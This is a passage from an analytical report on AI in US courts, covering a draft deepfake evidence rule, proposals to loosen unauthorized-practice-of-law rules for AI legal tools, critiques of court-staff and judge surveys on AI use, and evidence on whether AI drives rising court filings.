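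The committee has also drafted a deepfake rule, 901(c). In the voicemail case, the borrower would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the recording. If she did, the lender would have to persuade the judge that the voicemail was more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognised her voice would ordinarily not be enough. Under current law, the same dispute could go to the jury.

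Grossman and Judge Paul Grimm had proposed a different test. If a jury could reasonably find the item either real or fake, the judge would weigh its value as evidence against the risk that it will mislead or prejudice the jury. This gives judges more freedom, but a judge might exclude a recording that is probably genuine because it would do so much damage if it were fake. The committee's draft makes the outcome depend on one factual question, which is easier to apply consistently, but a recording with a 49 percent chance of being fake could still reach the jury.

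For now the committee is keeping 901(c) in reserve. Furman's reasons are that courts have dealt with few deepfakes and that only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges reported having faced the issue. Neither reason is very reassuring, because judges can report only the fakes that someone noticed, and the survey did not cover state courts, which handle most family and housing disputes. Still, having a rule ready is sensible because rulemaking takes years.

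The committee planned an October 2026 symposium on whether either rule is necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. State judges will therefore probably need the bench cards, or something like them, for several more years.

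It is unclear how many judges use the cards. NCSC has promoted them to judges, for example in *Artificial Intelligence in State Courts* (Clement and Robinson, 2025), a presentation that South Dakota's courts host on their website. That shows that the cards are circulating, but not that they have affected a ruling.

### AI and the unauthorized practice of law

Every US state prohibits the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), meaning doing legal work that the state reserves for lawyers. In NCSC's *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), the consortium argues that these prohibitions discourage companies from building AI tools for people who cannot get a lawyer.

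The need for legal help is large. Over four years, 66 percent of Americans had at least one legal problem, and they resolved only 49 percent of those problems. Among low-income households, 74 percent had a legal problem, and most did not seek legal help. The World Justice Project, which compares legal systems, ranks the United States 107th of 142 countries on whether people can get and afford civil justice. Creditors can win up to 95 percent of debt collection cases by default. These figures make a strong case for more help, but they don't show that chatbots provide it, and the consortium concedes that few AI legal tools have been rigorously studied.

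Most states distinguish legal information from legal advice. Anyone may explain the law in general, but only a lawyer may apply it to a person's situation and recommend what to do. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions can go from giving information to giving advice within a sentence.

The states also define UPL very differently. In Alaska, people break the rule only if they claim to be a lawyer and either represent someone in court or, for pay, give legal advice or prepare legal documents. Georgia bans everyone except licensed lawyers from "rendering or furnishing legal services or advice", and the ban explicitly covers companies. California also limits legal practice to licensed lawyers, but no statute defines the practice of law. Its courts have described it roughly as whatever lawyers do when they represent people, which gives software developers little guidance.

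Prosecutions for the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) are rare, but the penalties can be severe. In New York, some violations are felonies punishable by up to four years in prison. Lawyers report many of the alleged violations, and both lawyers and bar associations can also sue. In the consortium's webinar on the paper, Colin Rule, who runs the online dispute resolution company ODR.com, recalled leaving a market as soon as a state bar sent him a UPL letter. Butler (2026), in *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations*, reports Rule's view that companies most need clarity.

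### Three options for reform

The consortium offers states three options, which they can combine. The first is to permit AI legal tools that meet certain conditions. The second is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of services that rules against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) would otherwise forbid. The third is to narrow the definition of UPL so that it covers only people who pass themselves off as lawyers.

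A chatbot might read a tenant's eviction papers, ask about the state of her flat and advise her to answer that the landlord failed to make repairs. This is legal advice, because it applies the law to her facts and recommends a defence.

| Rule | Can the chatbot operate? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska's rule | Yes, even for a fee | Its provider must not present it as a lawyer |
| Georgia's rule | Probably not | Only licensed lawyers may give legal advice |
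| Option 1: permit vetted tools | Yes, once the provider registers | The provider must disclose that no lawyer is involved, test for accuracy, protect data and let users report errors |
| Option 2: sandbox | Yes, once the regulator admits it | On Utah's model, the provider must report data on its services, and the regulator can suspend it for harming users |
| Option 3: narrow the definition | Yes | Its provider must not present it as a lawyer |

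"Vetted" overstates how much checking the first option requires. Under the model text, which borrows from a North Carolina law on websites that fill in legal forms, a provider registers and attests that it meets the conditions, which include regular testing. The regulator can investigate and audit the provider, but the provider may do the testing itself, and no independent body has to check the chatbot before tenants use it. The strongest protection is that providers may not limit their liability, though this could also deter a small legal aid group from offering a free tool.

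The model text also leaves a gap by excluding general-purpose AI that nobody markets as a legal tool. The consortium presumably wanted to spare such products from registration, but the exclusion also denies them the rule's protection from UPL claims. In Georgia, the registered eviction chatbot would be protected, while ChatGPT could still face the old ban for giving the same tenant the same answer.

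Utah has run a regulatory sandbox since 2020. Its Supreme Court lets companies and nonprofits apply for provisional permission to offer legal services, and participants must report data that could reveal harm to consumers. According to NCSC, a Stanford analysis of five years of reforms found new services, benefits for many consumers and little evidence of harm. These findings are encouraging for regulatory reform but are weak evidence about AI, because no participant had used advanced generative AI to provide services.

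The consortium also acknowledges that companies hesitate to build a business on a sandbox permission that may expire, and that courts may lack the money and expertise for close supervision. The ABA Journal reported in March 2025 that nearly 30 participants were expected to leave after Utah tightened its rules. To reduce the burden on courts, the consortium suggests admitting companies in small groups or having an independent organisation certify them.

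### A flaw in the third option

The consortium's third option is meant to allow more legal help outside the courtroom while courts keep control over who may appear before them, but the model text does not achieve this. It makes unlicensed people liable for the unauthorised practice of law if they claim to be lawyers and also either represent someone in court or give legal advice. Read literally, it does not penalise a non-lawyer who admits having no licence and argues a tenant's case before a judge.

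The flaw comes from Alaska's rule, on which the consortium based the option. A judge could often still bar the person under separate rules on who may appear in court. But a state that adopted the text as written could no longer use UPL enforcement to stop the practice, which the consortium clearly did not intend.

A shorter version on NCSC's website, *Modernizing unauthorized practice of law regulations to embrace technology*, has nearly the opposite problem. It allows only licensed people to call themselves lawyers "and either" represent others in court or give legal advice. A reader could take this to reserve all legal advice to lawyers, which would ban the eviction chatbot. Butler describes the option in yet another way, as limiting UPL to human conduct, although the model text refers to "any person", and in law a company can be a person.

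A state could fix the problem with two separate prohibitions. The first would bar unlicensed people from representing others in court, whatever they call themselves. The second would bar them from claiming to be lawyers when they give advice or prepare documents.

### Is bad advice better than none?

The main objection to all three options is that bad legal advice can do serious harm. If the chatbot gets a deadline wrong, the tenant may lose her home. Unlike a lawyer, a software company may have no licence to lose and no professional duties to the client.

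The consortium replies that people already rely on AI for legal help, and that the current rules neither stop them nor make the tools safer. Dyane O'Leary of Suffolk University argued in the webinar that people who use an AI tool should be compared with people who have no support. Nathanael Player, of the Utah courts' self-help centre, said that Utah's sandbox uses a similar standard. The consortium would also keep ordinary negligence liability and consumer protection law.

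This reply is persuasive in the case of a tenant who would otherwise ignore the court papers and lose by default, but weaker in the case of one who would have called legal aid and trusts a chatbot instead. The baseline has also changed, because almost anyone with a phone can now ask a capable general-purpose chatbot for free. A specialised legal tool should have to show that it does better than those chatbots, which is a harder test than doing better than nothing.

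The third option protects consumers least. It depends partly on market forces and reputation, but someone facing eviction is rarely a repeat customer and may never learn that the advice was wrong. The first option seems the better starting point, as long as the regulator tests tools itself rather than relying on the provider's claims.

### What has happened since

One legal development that the consortium cited in favour of reform was a 2022 injunction from a federal judge in New York. It barred the state from enforcing its UPL rules against a programme run by Upsolve, a nonprofit whose trained non-lawyer volunteers advise people with debts. The judge held that the First Amendment protected their advice. In September 2025, a month after the consortium's paper, a federal appeals court vacated the injunction because the judge had applied too strict a test, and sent the case back. The decision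 does not undercut the consortium's policy argument, but it gives states less reason to fear that courts will force them to change their rules.

The consortium also cites antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that boards run by members of the profession they regulate are immune from antitrust claims only if the state actively supervises them. Many state bars consist largely of practising lawyers, so they could face such claims if they use UPL rules to shut out competitors.

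Reform in the states has been slow. When the paper came out, Washington and Minnesota were planning sandboxes, and a Colorado committee was considering changes for AI but had proposed nothing publicly. Law360's *Unlawful Law Practice Reforms Needed To Account For AI* reported the consortium's call for bar associations and supreme courts to rethink their rules. At the webinar that Butler reported on in February 2026, the panelists still disagreed about whether existing UPL law covers AI. Cathy Cunningham, a legal editor at Thomson Reuters, said that AI cannot break the rules because it is not a person. Player answered that the company behind it is a person, but he did not know whether a company would face consequences if ChatGPT gave legal advice.

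## What the surveys and interviews found

The consortium's guidance is based mostly on the judgment of the people who wrote it. To learn how people in the courts use AI and what worries them about it, the consortium has so far conducted two surveys of court staff and one set of interviews with judges. NCSC has also looked at whether AI is leading to more court cases.

### The 2025 survey

TRI's *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025) was the third in an annual series. The online questionnaire ran from 26 March to 15 April 2025, and 443 judges and court professionals answered it. Of the respondents, 59 percent were judges or law clerks, and 77 percent worked in state courts rather than county or municipal ones.

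Sixty-eight percent of respondents said their court had been short of staff in the past year, and 48 percent said they did not have enough time to do everything they wanted to do. Seventeen percent said their court used generative AI, and another 17 percent expected it to start within a year. Seventy percent said their court did not allow employees to use AI tools for court business, and 75 percent said it had provided no AI training. The published results show only yes and no answers to the question about permission, so the 70 percent may include people whose courts had never made a rule.

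Respondents expected AI to save them 2.8 hours a week after one year and 8.8 hours after five. These are guesses, mostly from people whose courts did not allow the tools. County and municipal staff expected to save the most, 13.1 hours a week within five years compared with 7.7 for state court staff. County and municipal staff may do more of the repetitive work that AI could take over, but 83 percent of them said their court did not allow AI, so few are likely to have tried it on the job.

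Some of the results seem to come from very few people. TRI found it "alarming" that 22 percent had no confidence at all in the security of their court's IT systems. It does not say how many people answered that question, but the percentages fit a group of 23, with 16 from state courts and seven from county or municipal ones. If that is right, the 22 percent was five people. The figures on technology budgets also fit a group of 23.

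TRI does not explain how it recruited respondents or how many people ignored the invitation. These omissions matter more than the sample size. The report mentions significance tests at the 95 percent level, which assume random sampling. If TRI invited its customers or people who attend its events, the respondents were probably more interested in technology than most court employees.

The press reported the results without these cautions. Bob Ambrogi of LawNext, a legal technology news site, saw "a striking paradox" in courts that were short of staff but reluctant to adopt AI. Above the Law ran the same text as *State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises And Staffing Crises*. Ambrogi gave the sample size and dates but wrote that 68 percent of courts reported shortages. The survey had counted people, several of whom may work for the same court. His wording came from Thomson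 Reuters' press release, *U.S State Courts are cautious about GenAI* (2025). He also repeated its statement that 45 percent had seen their caseloads rise since the previous year, although the survey's figure covers two years.

There may be no paradox, because the staff shortages could themselves explain the slow adoption of AI. A short-staffed court has few people to test a tool, write a policy or train colleagues. TRI could have checked whether short-staffed courts were less likely to use AI, but its published tables do not include that comparison. The survey also does not show that AI relieves shortages, because it measured only people's expectations. Warren (2025), writing for TRI, still described many courts as lagging behind the private sector and perhaps missing a chance to reduce their backlogs.

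### The 2026 survey

TRI's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), published on 7 August, is a much smaller study. It combines a questionnaire that 116 people answered with two focus groups of 15 court professionals. Its method note also omits how participants were recruited.

Fifty-nine percent of respondents reported staff shortages in the past year. An "overwhelming majority" used AI at work in some way, mostly through public tools such as ChatGPT. But just over 10 percent said their court had built AI into its operations, and more than 70 percent said it had not and had no plans to do so within a year. About half said their court had an AI policy, guiding principles or a governance committee.

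Together, these answers mean that some people use AI in courts with no policy on it, or none they know about. This is probably the survey's most useful finding for a court manager, because a clerk could be pasting a sealed document into a public chatbot with no rule against it.

Drafting and editing were the most common uses of AI. About half of the judges and law clerks used it for legal research, but only 2 percent of all respondents used it for scheduling, though many called that task labour-intensive. One judge had lost a clerk to funding problems and now used AI to transcribe hearings and to compare material with case law and statutes. This is the survey's clearest example of AI making up for a shortage, but it is slightly worrying because the clerk would normally have checked the work.

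A third of respondents worried most about over-reliance on AI at the expense of professional skills, much as in 2025. Two-thirds named hallucinations and other errors as a barrier to adoption, whereas in 2025 only 1 percent chose inaccurate results as their greatest worry. The figures differ largely because the questions were different. People asked for only their greatest worry may leave out others they consider serious.

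Almost two-thirds of respondents said they were seeing more AI-written filings from self-represented litigants, and 35 percent blamed AI for longer or more inconsistent filings. A third reported more undisclosed use of AI to fake or enhance evidence, which one of the consortium's bench cards addresses. These figures are based on impressions, and a clerk may mistake a badly organised filing for an AI-written one or fail to notice a good fake.

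### What changed between the surveys

If both surveys were random samples, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way in 2025 and 9 in 2026. Chance would keep a result within that margin of the true figure 19 times out of 20. For a percentage near 50, the formula is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of respondents. Because chance affects both years' results, the margin for a change between them would be about 10 points.

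| Question | 2025 (443 people) | 2026 (116 people) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the court short of staff in the past year? | 68% | 59% | Within chance |
| Does the court provide AI training? | 25% | 39% | Larger than chance |
| Does the court use AI? | 17% ("using GenAI") | Just over 10% (AI built into operations) | Not comparable |
| Will AI help state courts or hurt them? | No comparable result | 56% help, 44% hurt | Not applicable |

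The apparent fall in shortages could therefore be due to chance differences in who answered. Of those surveyed, 56 percent expect AI to help state courts, but the true share could be anywhere from 47 to 65 percent, so optimists may not be a majority.

The rise in training is more convincing. A larger share of state courts in the sample does not explain it, because even among state court staff only 27 percent reported training in 2025. But a difference in how respondents were recruited could still explain it, since people who have taken an AI course may be more willing to answer questions about AI. The consortium launched its AI literacy course between the two surveys, but neither survey can show whether the course contributed to the rise.

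The wording of the question about AI use changed too much for a comparison. A court that lets its staff use a chatbot might count as "using GenAI" without having built AI into its case management.

The answers about virtual hearings are another reason for caution. In 2025, 84 percent said that these hearings increased access to justice, but in 2026 just under two-thirds did. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a year. The figures may differ because TRI put the 2025 question only to the 80 percent of respondents whose courts held virtual hearings, in which case the 84 percent would be 67 percent of the whole sample.

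NCSC's *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment* summarizes the second survey with percentages but no sample size, so court leaders who read only this summary will not see how small the survey was.

### Thirteen judges who already use AI

For *Judicial Use of Generative AI: Lessons Learned*, the governance and ethics working group interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states. The interviews, held in October and November 2025, were anonymous and lasted about an hour each. Amy Cyphert, a law professor and co-author, said in West Virginia University's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026) that people had been discussing guidance and risks without much data on what judges were doing.

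According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, the judges mainly used AI to suggest ideas for speeches, plan legal education events, update staff training and transcribe meeting notes. Some also used it to summarise filings or think of questions for oral argument. Some had tried drafting opinions with it, but only after deciding the case themselves. The consortium's guidance now treats drafting opinions with AI as high risk.

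Several judges compared AI to an intern and gave it only questions to which they already knew the general answer. This is a sensible precaution because a judge who knows the area will notice a strange answer, but it keeps judges from using AI on unfamiliar questions, where they need the most help.

The most valuable finding is that several judges had stopped using AI for legal research because, with all the checking, it "did not save them time in the end", even though the judges named efficiency as the main benefit of AI. Suppose an AI tool saves a judge 40 minutes on a research memo that cites twelve cases. If it takes four minutes to open each case and confirm what it holds, checking takes 48 minutes and the judge has lost time. By contrast, someone who attended a meeting can check a summary of it in a minute or two. Neither survey's published account makes clear whether respondents subtracted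 checking time when they predicted savings of about nine hours a week, so those forecasts may be too high.

The judges feared hallucinations most, and many had received a fictitious case or a wrong description of a real one. They also worried about public confidence, the jobs of transcribers and clerks, and a surge in filings from self-represented litigants. One spoke of "cognitive atrophy" among lawyers who let AI think for them.

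To protect confidential material, some judges kept nonpublic documents out of free tools, while others relied on private or incognito modes. The second precaution may be weaker than it sounds, because a browser's incognito mode hides the session from other users of the same computer but still sends the text to the AI company.

All 13 judges used generative AI, but the working group had picked early adopters, so this doesn't show how common its use is among judges. NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* acknowledges this limitation. It also calls the judges a cross-section of the judiciary, which is true only of the kinds of court they sat in.

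All 13 also insisted that judges must make the decisions. This is a little more informative, since one might expect enthusiasts to be the most willing to delegate. But few judges would admit to an interviewer, even anonymously, that a chatbot decides their cases. The sample is also small. If one judge in five disagreed, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that a random group of 13 included none who did.

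Law360 opened its article by calling the interviews a "survey" in which every judge used generative AI. It identified the judges as early adopters in the next sentence and later gave the number of judges interviewed. West Virginia University's press release includes the number but omits that the working group had looked for early adopters.

According to NCSC's *How judges are using GenAI*, the consortium covered the subject in a webinar with Cyphert and Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* summarizes the interviews and notes that they were limited in scope and involved a small group. It describes judges who load court rules into an AI system and instruct it to answer only from those documents, cite its sources and flag uncertainty. Other judges ask for a primer on technical terms before an expert testifies.

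The Cyberjustice summary treats bias as a subtler danger than invented cases. An AI system asked for a legal framework on employment discrimination may favour the employer because defence lawyers publish more commentary online. A judge could check every citation in such an answer and find nothing wrong. The summary goes too far in calling hallucinations relatively easy to detect. Cyphert's own view was that they are only sometimes easy to catch.

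### How many judges use AI?

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) is a better source for this question because it used a random sample. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues listed 1,738 federal judges, drew 502 of them by sampling each type of court separately, and emailed them a questionnaire in December 2025. The study is separate from the consortium, though Linna belongs to the working group that wrote the February 2025 guide.

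Of the 112 judges who replied, 61.6 percent had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent. The judges preferred specialised legal products to general chatbots, whereas respondents to the 2026 state survey mostly used public tools. The difference may reflect which tools each court system pays for.

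Although the judges were selected at random, nearly four in five did not reply, which could have biased the results. The 9-point margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling. The true share of AI users among the 502 could range from about 14 percent, if none of those who did not reply used AI, to about 91 percent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but judges with no interest in AI may well have deleted the email. Jaitley and colleagues discuss this problem at length and say they cannot tell which way it skewed the results. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reported the response rate near the top.

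The questionnaire also offered more specific answers about permission than the yes or no in TRI's results. About 20 percent of the federal judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, 18 percent discouraged it without a ban, and 24 percent had no official policy. State courts may be stricter, but the federal answers show that a simple "no" can cover a ban, discouragement, or the lack of a policy.

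The study left out state judges, who make up most of the American judiciary. The consortium could fill this gap by surveying a random sample of them and publishing the response rate. Even a few hundred replies from such a sample would be more informative than the same number from another open questionnaire.

### Is AI increasing court filings?

NCSC's brief *Is GenAI revolutionizing court filings?* examined a rise in contract cases, which include debt collection, foreclosure and landlord-tenant disputes. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) reports the brief's main figures. Contract filings rose 21 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023, but there were no similar increases in other civil cases. NCSC suggested that AI might be part of the reason, because it makes complaints easier to write.

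ChatGPT can explain almost none of the 2022 increase, the larger of the two, because OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Part of the rise may be a recovery from the pandemic, when debt claims slowed.

In Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, NCSC researcher Diane Robinson said that court administrators do not know for certain whether AI is increasing filings. She thought AI was a possible explanation for a rise in contract cases, because tort and real estate cases were not rising and she saw no economic cause. She added that both debt collectors and self-represented litigants could be using AI.

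Her comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. A chatbot can draft a complaint about a car accident as easily as one about an unpaid bill, so if AI were the main cause, tort cases should have risen too. Self-represented people are also unlikely to have filed the extra debt cases, because they are usually the defendants in such cases.

A few large companies account for more of the increase. In Indiana, the ten biggest filers brought 28 percent of debt cases in 2019 and 47 percent in 2024. LVNV Funding, a debt buyer, increased its filings by 350 percent in the places Pew's article covers. A company that files thousands of nearly identical complaints could produce them from a template long before ChatGPT. AI may have made this even cheaper, but the increase is probably due more to companies deciding to sue more people.

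Newer figures fit this explanation. NCSC's *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* shows that contract filings in the reporting states and territories grew from about 762,000 in 2021 to more than 1.3 million in 2025. Cases brought by sellers and creditors grew fastest, while tort and property cases grew modestly. NCSC attributes the increase largely to debt collection and does not mention AI as a cause.

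There is stronger evidence that self-represented litigants are writing with AI, though it comes from federal courts. *Pro Se Automation* studies about 4.6 million federal civil cases not filed by prisoners. According to The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*, the researchers ran 1,600 randomly chosen complaints through Pangram, software that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged rose to 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026.

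These results make the impressions of the state court staff more believable. They do not show that AI caused the extra lawsuits, because some of these people would have sued anyway and written the complaint themselves. The federal district of Vermont is a more suggestive case. Filings by people without lawyers rose there from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal year 2024, nearly all because applicants for green cards or citizenship sued to make the immigration agency decide their delayed cases. Guides on Reddit recommend Microsoft's Copilot for drafting the complaint. But the guides may have mattered as much as the chatbot, because they told people that they could sue.
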